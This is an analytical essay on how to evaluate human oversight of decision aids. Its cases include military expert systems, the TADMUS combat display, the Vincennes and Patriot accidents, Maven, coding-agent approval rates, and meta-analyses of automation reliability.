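In 1987, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied technicians who were using an expert system to find faults in a piece of electromechanical equipment. The technicians were supposed to supply the tests and readings that the program requested. This didn't work when a case differed from what the designers had foreseen. The technicians then needed their own understanding of the equipment to see that the program had gone wrong and to find a way forward. A designer who treats the user as a source of readings is therefore relying on that person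 to do much harder work when the program is least helpful.

In 1986, DARPA and the Air Force began building a far more ambitious system, the Pilot's Associate, as an electronic crew member for combat aircraft. According to a history by the Good Science Project, it combined five expert systems, which planned the mission, monitored the aircraft, assessed the situation, suggested tactics and communicated with the pilot.

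In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The system identified a stuck fuel valve and dealt with it, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data.

These demonstrations measured which tasks the software could perform and how quickly. They did not compare pilots with and without the system, so they could not show whether it helped anyone fly or fight better. Lockheed's test plan included an evaluation with people in the cockpit, but it was the successful software demonstrations that persuaded the Air Force to continue in 1988 and 1989.

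When the engineers combined the five systems, they found that the systems had separate objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which a pilot in combat has little time to resolve. Lockheed responded with a map of plans and goals, which the software used to infer what the pilot was trying to do and to make its advice consistent with that. This helped, but the system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the positions that would result from them. By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not enter service. Two of the Air Force officers who ran the project wrote that year that engineers lacked methods for checking whether such a system was correct.

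A Navy expert system from the same DARPA initiative did enter service. It helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor monitor ships and plan operations. The developers installed it in a room near the headquarters and fed it the same live data, but kept it isolated so it could not affect real operations. Experienced officers used it there and reported problems, which the developers fixed. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes, and its first component went into regular use.

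The time saved is not evidence that the plans were better. But running the system alongside the real work tested it on cases nobody had written for it, before anyone depended on its advice. The Pilot's Associate had no equivalent, because its early tests used scenarios its developers had prepared. The Navy's task was also easier, since headquarters staff have more time than a fighter pilot and more room for a computer.

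### Scoring people by agreement with an AI

Some recent experiments on AI advice, including the aircraft survey in nine countries and the strike scenarios with Israeli soldiers, also measure how far people follow the advice. A measure that treats agreement as a sign of good judgment can rate a worse reviewer above a better one.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One reviewer accepts them all. Another rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones but also 2 of the right ones.

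| | Agreement with the AI | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects 9 recommendations | 91 | 95 |

An evaluation that scored reviewers against the AI's answers would rank them in the wrong order and count every AI error they were led to accept as a success. The strike timing trial similarly scored people against the aid's own ranking, so anyone who shared the officers' reasons for an early attack got the worst marks.

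When nobody can check the right answer afterwards, an evaluator can ask experienced people to judge the cases before they see the AI's recommendations, and can repeat some cases to measure how consistent the judges are. Some cases should depend on facts the AI does not receive. The results for those cases should be reported separately, because averaging them with the rest produced the Navy aid's factor of five. The Navy's panel needed four officers for a day and a half.

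## Trials of displays that organised evidence for combat teams

The aids that Siegel and Madden tested in 1980 gave officers a score to accept or dispute. By the end of the 1980s, a group of psychologists had concluded that a score was the wrong kind of help for people who must decide within minutes. They wanted computers to present the evidence so that experts could take it in quickly and draw their own conclusions. In the 1990s the Navy built a display on this principle and tested it with officers who command ships.

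### Recognition and its critics

The Army Research Institute began a programme in 1985 to make decision research more useful to practitioners. In 1989 it funded a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, which led to the book *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). Gary Klein presented his recognition-primed decision model in the book. His studies of fire commanders also received Army funding.

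In this model, a commander who recognises a familiar type of situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next, and what course of action is usual. He imagines carrying out that action. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan, or drops it and tries the next most typical one.

In one of Klein's cases, a commander faced a fire in a laundry chute. He had seen no smoke from the front of the building, so he judged that the fire was just starting and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that the fire had already passed them. He then saw smoke under the roof, realised the whole building was at risk, switched his crews to search and rescue, and called for a second unit. Everyone got out, but the building was gutted.

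In the same book, William Rouse and John Valusek explained why decision analysis had disappointed in military command, although it had worked well for choosing airport sites and managing blood banks. It was too slow to use in combat, so someone would have to work out the best choice beforehand, without knowing what the options would be.

Decision analysts replied that recognition fails when the expert misreads the situation. The usual action is then the wrong one, and imagining how it will go may not expose the mistake, because it starts from the same misreading. The fire commander was lucky that his crews could report back within minutes. Raanan Lipshitz, who favoured the new approach, acknowledged that classical researchers were quick to point out the danger of filling gaps in the evidence from memory and background knowledge, but he thought they overlooked how useful this is when the evidence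 is missing or unreliable.

Klein's interviews could not settle the dispute. He conceded that he could not rule out that the commanders were comparing options unconsciously, though he thought the burden of proof lay with those who believed they were. Even a perfect account of how experts decide would not show how often they are right.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers, warships with an advanced air-defence system. Officers had made 103 judgments about what was happening. They made about 87 per cent of these by matching what they saw to something familiar, and the rest by building a story to explain the evidence. When choosing what to do, they compared several options only 5 per cent of the time. But another Navy study found that people trained in air defence showed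 several well-known errors of judgment in their normal duties, including a bias towards confirming evidence, which Tolcott's team had also found in Army analysts. The Navy's designers therefore wanted a display that would help officers recognise a situation faster and notice if they had misread it.

### Errors without the new display

The display came out of TADMUS, the Navy programme that followed the Vincennes shootdown. The researchers focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer in a ship's combat information centre, who together decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat and how to respond.

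Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, counted 148 errors by ten teams in early trial sessions that simulated encounters in the Persian Gulf. The most common error was losing track of the overall situation, which happened 33 times, but 18 of those came from a single scenario. Teams failed to act on a message from one of their own members 21 times and were slow to detect or respond to an important aircraft or ship 15 times.

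Scoring the teams was difficult because most real encounters of this kind end with the aircraft flying away, and the scenarios ended that way too. A ship can learn something about an aircraft's intentions by turning and watching whether the aircraft turns too. Only one team did this. The researchers thought it was an excellent idea but could not mark the other teams down for not thinking of it.

The later baseline test used six pairs of serving officers, with Navy personnel playing the supporting roles so that weak support would not distort the results. Each pair faced four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 important contacts. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly counted only errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. They found an average of 14 such errors, and the officers carried out only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

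Most of the errors were omissions, such as taking no defensive measures when an aircraft came within firing range. Officers also forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. The researchers attributed many of these errors to overloaded memory and attention. That is plausible for a mistaken track number, but it is impossible to tell from an error count alone whether an officer forgot a warning or decided against giving one.

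Experienced officers may recognise most situations, but in demanding scenarios they still failed to take half of the required actions, which limits what the incident analysis can prove.

### The display, module by module

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the first prototype's six modules in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The upper half of the screen was for quick decisions about a single contact.

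- The track summary listed its speed, course, altitude and other data with clear labels, along with the computer's own assessment of whether it was a threat.
- The track history drew its path by range and altitude, with the reach of its weapons and of the ship's. An officer could see that an aircraft was descending without remembering its altitude from a minute earlier.
- The response manager showed a bar for each planned action, running from the earliest to the latest moment at which it would work, and a pointer moved along as the aircraft approached. Colours separated completed actions from those still to do.

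Below these, a comparison module used coloured squares to show which features fitted a typical threat. A priority list ranked all the contacts and gave alerts. The sixth module, called the basis for assessment, set out the evidence about one contact.

Its design came from research on jurors, who turn the evidence in a trial into a story and choose the verdict that fits it. The officer selected a hypothesis about the contact, and the module listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions he would have to accept to believe it. A simplified example might look like this:

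| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Descending towards the ship; no answer to radio warnings | No hostile radar signal | It carries a weapon |
| Not a threat | No hostile radar signal | Descending towards the ship; no answer to radio warnings | Its radio cannot receive the warnings |

The column of assumptions may be the most useful, because it shows the officer what to check. If the case for a threat rests on the assumption that the aircraft is armed, he can send a friendly aircraft to look. The module also shows contrary evidence to an officer who has already made up his mind.

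However, a list does not weigh the evidence. Suppose that one in 200 aircraft approaching in this way intends to attack, and that an attacker is four times as likely as a harmless aircraft to ignore the radio and five times as likely to descend. If the two signs are independent, the odds of an attack are 20 to 199, a probability of about 9 per cent. A display with two entries under "for" and none under "against" could easily suggest a much higher figure. Edwards's method would have done this calculation, but someone would have had to supply the ratios. The module also worked from a fixed set of possible conclusions, so it could not show any that its designers had left out. The fault-tree experiments had exposed the same weakness.

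The designers said they were supporting decisions without automating them, and officers could call up the raw data on any contact. But the computer still classified contacts, ranked them and prompted actions. In the trial that followed, officers asked for a way to override the computer's priorities and threat assessments.

### The trial with eight teams

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested the prototype with eight expert teams. After training and two practice runs, each team played two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions close to shore, in which many contacts appeared in a short time and a good number had unclear intentions.

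| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings given and fire-control radar aimed at aircraft | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Messages clarifying earlier ones | No overall difference |
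| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical. Identifying these earlier is an advantage because it leaves more time and more options. The drop in messages about sensor data makes sense, because officers could read on the screen what they would otherwise have had to ask for. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but its results section reports no overall change. Within that category, questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals became less common, but questions about a contact's location did not, as one would expect given that the prototype had no link to the main map.

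The evidence is weaker than the list of results suggests. The test for sensor messages barely reached the usual significance level, and its arithmetic implies that it treated the data as 16 independent comparisons, although only eight teams took part. If results from the same team tend to be alike, the test overstates the evidence.

A more serious gap is that the defensive measure counted only the threats that officers acted against, so it gave a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. A commanding officer who took defensive action against every approaching aircraft would have scored perfectly, yet the incident that prompted the programme was a false alarm. Warnings and radar use did not increase, which is some sign that the prototype had not simply made officers quicker to act against everything. But the researchers had predicted that officers who understood the situation better would delay these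 provocative steps. When they found no difference, they reported that several experts thought the steps might be a poor measure in these scenarios.

The trial also compared the whole prototype with no prototype, so it cannot show whether the evidence module helped or whether any benefit came entirely from the clearer altitude plot and the reminders.

### Where officers looked

Observers checked each officer once a minute and found him using the prototype in 66 per cent of checks. Both officers mostly used the upper half, which gave quick summaries. They said the evidence module helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They disliked the module of coloured squares, and the designers dropped it from the second version.

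Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, then fitted seven officers with eye trackers. The officers looked at the prototype about five or six times a minute, and commanding officers looked for longer each time than tactical action officers did. The researchers had analysed data on individual modules from only one officer, who answered questions about still pictures of the display. He looked at the evidence module in one trial out of five when asked what priority a contact should have, and in every trial when asked why his assessment might be wrong, although he then also searched most of the rest of the screen.

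One officer cannot establish a general pattern, and the researchers called the results preliminary. But he consulted the evidence reliably when someone asked him to doubt himself, which matters because nobody may ask in a real encounter. The overconfidence experiments had also found that asking people why they might be wrong worked better than asking for reasons on both sides.

Officers in the main trial rated the prototype's usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. But Schmorrow (1998), in a benchmark usability study of the display, found that the second version missed its targets for completed tasks and ease of use, although every participant enjoyed using it. Users rated six parts of the system but not the evidence module, so this study could not show whether people found that module easy to use either.

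The programme planned to combine the display with training in its last experiment. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, proposed to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Any difference could come from the display, about five and a half hours of training, or the two together. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, which gave a limited way to separate the two effects.

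### Evidence for and against in AI systems

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a similar role for AI, which he called evaluative AI. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything. Thao Le, Miller and others tested a version in 2024 and found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation. People also relied on the AI less, and slightly more often failed to use it when it would have helped. Their study is better evidence about the format itself than the Navy's trial, though it did not involve expert teams under pressure.

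The 2026 strike experiments in *Black Box Warfare* were closer to the Navy's setting, but they could not show whether the added source data helped the soldiers judge the targets better.

The entries on the Navy officer's screen came from sensors and fixed rules, and he could check them against the raw data, whereas a language model that lists arguments on both sides chooses and words the evidence itself. If it has misread a contract, the same misreading may appear in both columns and mislead even a reviewer who compares them carefully. Each entry therefore needs a link to the passage it is based on. Reviewers could also have to name the strongest reason to reject a recommendation before approving it, so that in every case they face the question that led the Navy officer to check the evidence.

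## Evidence from systems in use

The Navy tested its combat display in simulated encounters, but a real encounter had prompted the work. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's recordings do not fit well with either of the ways writers describe the shootdown, often as a case of overreliance on a computer and now sometimes as a case of people wrongly rejecting its output.

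### Iran Air Flight 655

Tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded the airliner's height, speed and position second by second. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by Iranian military and civilian aircraft, 27 minutes late and climbed normally towards Dubai. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and when the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment fell from desks in the combat information centre. The flight lasted seven minutes. The ship's commander, Captain Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible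 threat.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending in the last minute; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Identification code | One that any aircraft can send | A military one linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its centre line | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

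Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a device on the aircraft answers with a code. Fogarty traced the military code to the way one readout worked. An operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the readout still picked up replies from around the airfield because the operator had to move its range setting by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of the weather, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The operator did trust a machine's output here, but the code it displayed probably came from a different aircraft.

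Nobody fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. Altitude did not appear on the large shared screens, so anyone who wanted it had to read it from a small console display. Fogarty thought the operator who called out the descent might have confused altitude with distance. Shrinking distances such as "eleven, ten, nine" could sound like an aircraft losing altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator, convinced that he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

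The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He said he had worked with the people reporting and had "no reason to doubt them". His mistake resembles overreliance on automation, except that he relied on colleagues instead of the computer.

Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The investigation does not support that claim. In his comments on the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgment. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. One operator classified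 the airliner as unknown and assumed to be hostile, and another labelled it an F-14 on the shared screen.

Two facts in the Aegis data, the steady climb and the ordinary code, suggested an airliner. Neither was conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft had used the same type of code and had flown along civilian airways. The crew departed from accurate data, but they did not reject a correct identification, because the computer had not given them one.

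The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone had determined the decision to fire, because without it the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight towards him and not answering warnings.

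The airliner's failure to answer the warnings did little to distinguish it from an attacker, because a harmless airliner could easily have stayed silent too. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for.

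Experience may have misled the crew about the base rate as well. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of those challenges and airliners for only two. But those figures covered only aircraft that had already worried a ship's crew, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July alone.

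The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, because of its path, the absence of radar signals from it and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. The comparison is imperfect because the airliner was not heading for Sides and Sides was not fighting gunboats, but it shows that a crew could reach the right conclusion with the information then available.

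Crowe recommended that the shared screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the altitude plot in the TADMUS display later did so. Ding (2024) argues that the choices of the officials and contractors who decide how the military develops software were central both to this accident and to the Army's errors with the Patriot missile in 2003.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In both cases, the people supervising Patriot let it act on a wrong classification.

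Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced its automatic mode to an earlier system, Safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that engineers built Safeguard to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could confuse it and waiting could be disastrous. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance for units was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the results, and Hawley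 thinks this led to complacency.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine threatening Iraqi missiles, and none caused damage. But the board found that the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

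Such a large difference makes even a very low error rate dangerous. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, yet two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. At one mistake per 4,500 sorties, about half of the engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. These rates are rough, because one sortie might pass several Patriot units and another none. But they show why an operator who had seen the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly could still have good reason to question an order to fire.

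The board also found problems that better operator training alone could not have solved. The coded signals that should have identified friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Patriot had weak links to other radars and aircraft, and some units had poor contact even with their own battalion headquarters. A crew that doubted a classification might therefore have had no quick way to check it.

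### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders added a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. Hawley describes how this check failed in the second incident.

Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The units below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own radar, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18.

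Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that Patriot crews trusted the system's classifications over contradictory human observations. That poorly fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, in which the officer had not decided to accept the classification because he did not realise that his order amounted to permission to fire. Hawley also doubts that the crew knew they had hit a friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry decided that the officer had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought was a clear case of hindsight bias.

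The board did agree with him about training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the board criticised the Army for teaching crews "rote drills" instead of judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not cover this. Crews who had never seen the system make this mistake were unlikely to recognise it in combat.

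### Warnings before the accidents

Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about its use of automatic mode but did not publish it then. In 2004 he found a copy on the desk of one of the accident investigators, who told him it had "predicted everything that happened". The Army Research Laboratory published a version in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a note for the Army Research Institute, named Patriot as a system whose operators now monitored a computer. Hawley warned that such operators could lose track of the situation and lose the skills they needed to take over. They might notice an abnormal event late and take too long to respond.

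The note predicted types of error rather than particular accidents, and it did not mention false missile tracks or faulty identification signals. It suggested displays that changed to suit the situation and automation that could hand tasks back to people, but warned that both could create new work and new errors. Hawley's team was building a simulator on a desktop computer to test these ideas, because few suitable laboratories existed. The Army therefore had a sound general warning but little evidence about which remedy would work.

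After 2003, the Army gave crews' superiors more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews how to question a classification. According to Hawley, it did not make training much longer, and similar errors continued in tests when crews met situations they had not practised. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This prevented more mistakes of the same kind, but approval could easily take longer than a ballistic missile took to arrive.

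The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley doubted that people could stay alert for hours while monitoring a system and then take over within seconds. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot had mistaken both aircraft for missiles, so a compromise that used automatic mode for missiles and required approval only for aircraft would have removed the approval step from the cases that most needed human judgment.

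### Mechanisms without rates

Inquiries can establish how an accident happened in ways a laboratory cannot. No experimenter would have thought to test whether "bring your launchers to ready" could be understood as "fire". Recordings matter too, because memory is unreliable under stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statements with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said the airliner was diving, outside its airway and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. All three claims were wrong but matched what the crew believed.

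The Vincennes tapes recorded the actions of many operators, but investigators could not recover what the captain, his air defence adviser or the tactical action officer had done at their consoles. The decisions of these three mattered most, and investigators had to ask them what they had looked at.

A larger problem is that the accident investigations don't compare accidents with ordinary use. Suppose Patriot crews accept 95 per cent of the system's classifications without question, whether those are right or wrong. Then there is about a 90 per cent chance that both crews in any two accidents failed to question the system, the same as in any two successful engagements. Investigators who find that neither crew questioned it have found a plausible cause, but they cannot calculate how much this raised the risk without knowing how often crews questioned the system when nothing went wrong.

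Nobody holds an inquiry when an operator spots a false track and stops the missile. Hawley heard of several close calls in the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. Two or three famous accidents therefore can't show whether people more often trust a system too much or too little. The two cases also suggest opposite lessons, since more attention to the computer might have saved the airliner and less trust in it might have saved the Tornado.

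### Maven Smart System

The best-known American decision aid in military use today is the Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources, helps identify targets and speeds up the planning of attacks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe its spread in *Beyond Targeting*. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

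With Maven, 20 people in the corps reportedly did targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the figures show a reduction in staff, not time. The two units also operated almost two decades apart, so better communications, sensors and procedures could account for some of the difference.

The United States reportedly used Maven extensively in its 2026 war with Iran. According to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues, commanders got information in minutes that once took hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Admiral Brad Cooper said in March that advanced AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

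Speed and staffing figures do not show how carefully people reviewed the output. If twenty people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, and work the same hours, the human time available for each target falls by 99 per cent. That need not mean less scrutiny, because Maven can also save the time people once spent on clerical tasks such as finding reports, copying figures between systems and formatting orders. To tell whether clerical work or review has been cut, a researcher would need to know how long officers spend examining each proposed target and what evidence they open.

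The researcher would also need to know how often officers reject or change Maven's proposals, and how often they are right to do so. The public figures on Maven's speed, staffing and number of users don't include this information.

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, points out that if a system shows a commander only the target it ranks highest, the commander cannot choose an alternative the system left out. He describes a training exercise in which an AI system watching hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a man leaving in a simple disguise. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the man by his walk. One exercise is not enough to establish how common such omissions are, but a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not include them.

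Public knowledge of other countries' systems is no better. According to early reports about Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters, reviewers had only seconds to consider each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was setting that level, and studying only the reviewers would miss it.

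### What an approval rate can show

Civilian AI products can record far more ordinary use than accident inquiries can. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, often ask users for permission before acting. An agent's developer can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt its actions, but these counts are easy to misread.

Suppose two people each review 1,000 actions that a coding agent proposes, of which 20 would do damage.

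| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, of 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Sound actions refused, of 980 | 15 | 29 |
| Share of all actions approved | 97% | 97% |

The first user catches most of the harmful actions, while the second does no better than someone refusing at random. Their approval rates are identical because most of the agent's actions are sound, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of all its actions.

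An overall approval rate also gives a change that a programmer can easily undo the same weight as a command that deletes the only copy of a database.

Interruptions are no easier to interpret, because a user may stop an agent after noticing an error, remembering a requirement or changing his mind. An experienced user might let the agent act without asking for approval, watch its progress and step in when it goes wrong. His approval rate would rise to 100 per cent even though he was still supervising.

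People supervising an automated system sometimes do best by not intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual's instructions, pilots stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

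A log of normal launches would look the same for a pilot who was monitoring closely and one who was daydreaming. An instructor could tell them apart in a simulator by making the launch go wrong. The developer of a coding agent could test a user's attention in much the same way by inserting a few harmful requests into a copy of the user's project, where approving them would do no damage.

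## Reviews that pool many experiments

A test with planted errors shows how well the users of one product watch it. To find out whether a result holds for other people and other machines, researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. They start by converting every result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people average 70 correct answers alone and 76 with an aid, and the standard deviation is 12, the effect is 0.5. The pooled effect is then a weighted average:

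pooled effect = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here gᵢ is the effect in experiment i, vᵢ is its uncertainty due to chance, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between experiments. More precise experiments, usually the larger ones, get more weight.

A pooled average may not describe any of the people studied. If an aid raises beginners' scores by 0.8 in one experiment and lowers experts' scores by 0.4 in another, weighting the two equally gives a pooled benefit of 0.2. Kluger and DeNisi's review of feedback found an average gain, but more than a third of the interventions did harm. Pooling also puts speed, accuracy and quality on one scale, although a gain in one may be worth far more than an equal gain in another.

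### The 70 per cent threshold

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies to estimate how accurate a diagnostic aid must be before it helps. A diagnostic aid reports the state of something, such as whether two aircraft are on course to collide. *Separation Management*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes their method. They gave each comparison a score: −1 if people did significantly worse with the aid than without it, 0 if there was no significant difference, and 1 if they did significantly better. A few comparisons scored −2 or 2. A straight line through the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77 per cent.

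Below that threshold, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Since anyone can ignore a bad aid, this implies that people keep using poor aids or lose time dealing with them.

Rein and his team repeated the analysis because the agency had to decide whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough for controllers' main radar screens. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three. They dropped the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, among others, because they thought it lacked a comparable condition without automation. They also measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people took part. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, close to the earlier figure, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent.

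The threshold is less certain than even that interval suggests. All nine negative results came from two studies by one research group, using similar flight tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. In one of the two, people did slightly worse even with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. In another study, which used an artificial search task, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. Only one study tested certified air traffic controllers, who gained almost nothing from a 67 per cent reliable aid and about half a standard deviation from a 75 per cent reliable one.

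The kind of error an aid makes also matters. One study compared two aids that were each right 60 per cent of the time. The first caught every real problem but also raised the alarm in 80 per cent of harmless cases, and people using it did more than two standard deviations worse than people with no aid. The second missed 80 per cent of the problems but never gave a false alarm, and people using it did anywhere from one standard deviation worse to slightly better than people with no aid. Participants had other work to do, and Sorkin and Woods had warned in 1985 that extra alarms could overload an operator in that position.

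Reliability also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. Suppose a program warns of 80 out of 100 conflicts and gives 80 false alarms. If the evaluator counts only those 180 events, the program is right 44 per cent of the time. Adding 820 pairs of aircraft that were never close, and that the program correctly ignored, raises the figure to 90 per cent. Similarly, the agency's program passed the 65 per cent mark when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for a large set of harmless encounters, and fell below 39 per cent when they did not.

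So 70 per cent accuracy is a poor acceptance test for an AI system, because an aid that accurate can greatly help someone who is right 55 per cent of the time but adds little for someone who is right 95 per cent of the time. An organisation would learn more by measuring how accurate its staff are on the same cases without the system, and by looking separately at the kinds of case where the system does badly.

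### More automation and harder falls

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to test the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis is that the more of a job the automation does, the better performance is while it works and the worse performance is when it fails. They ranked an aid as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. They based this ranking partly on Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

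Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the score rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
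| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

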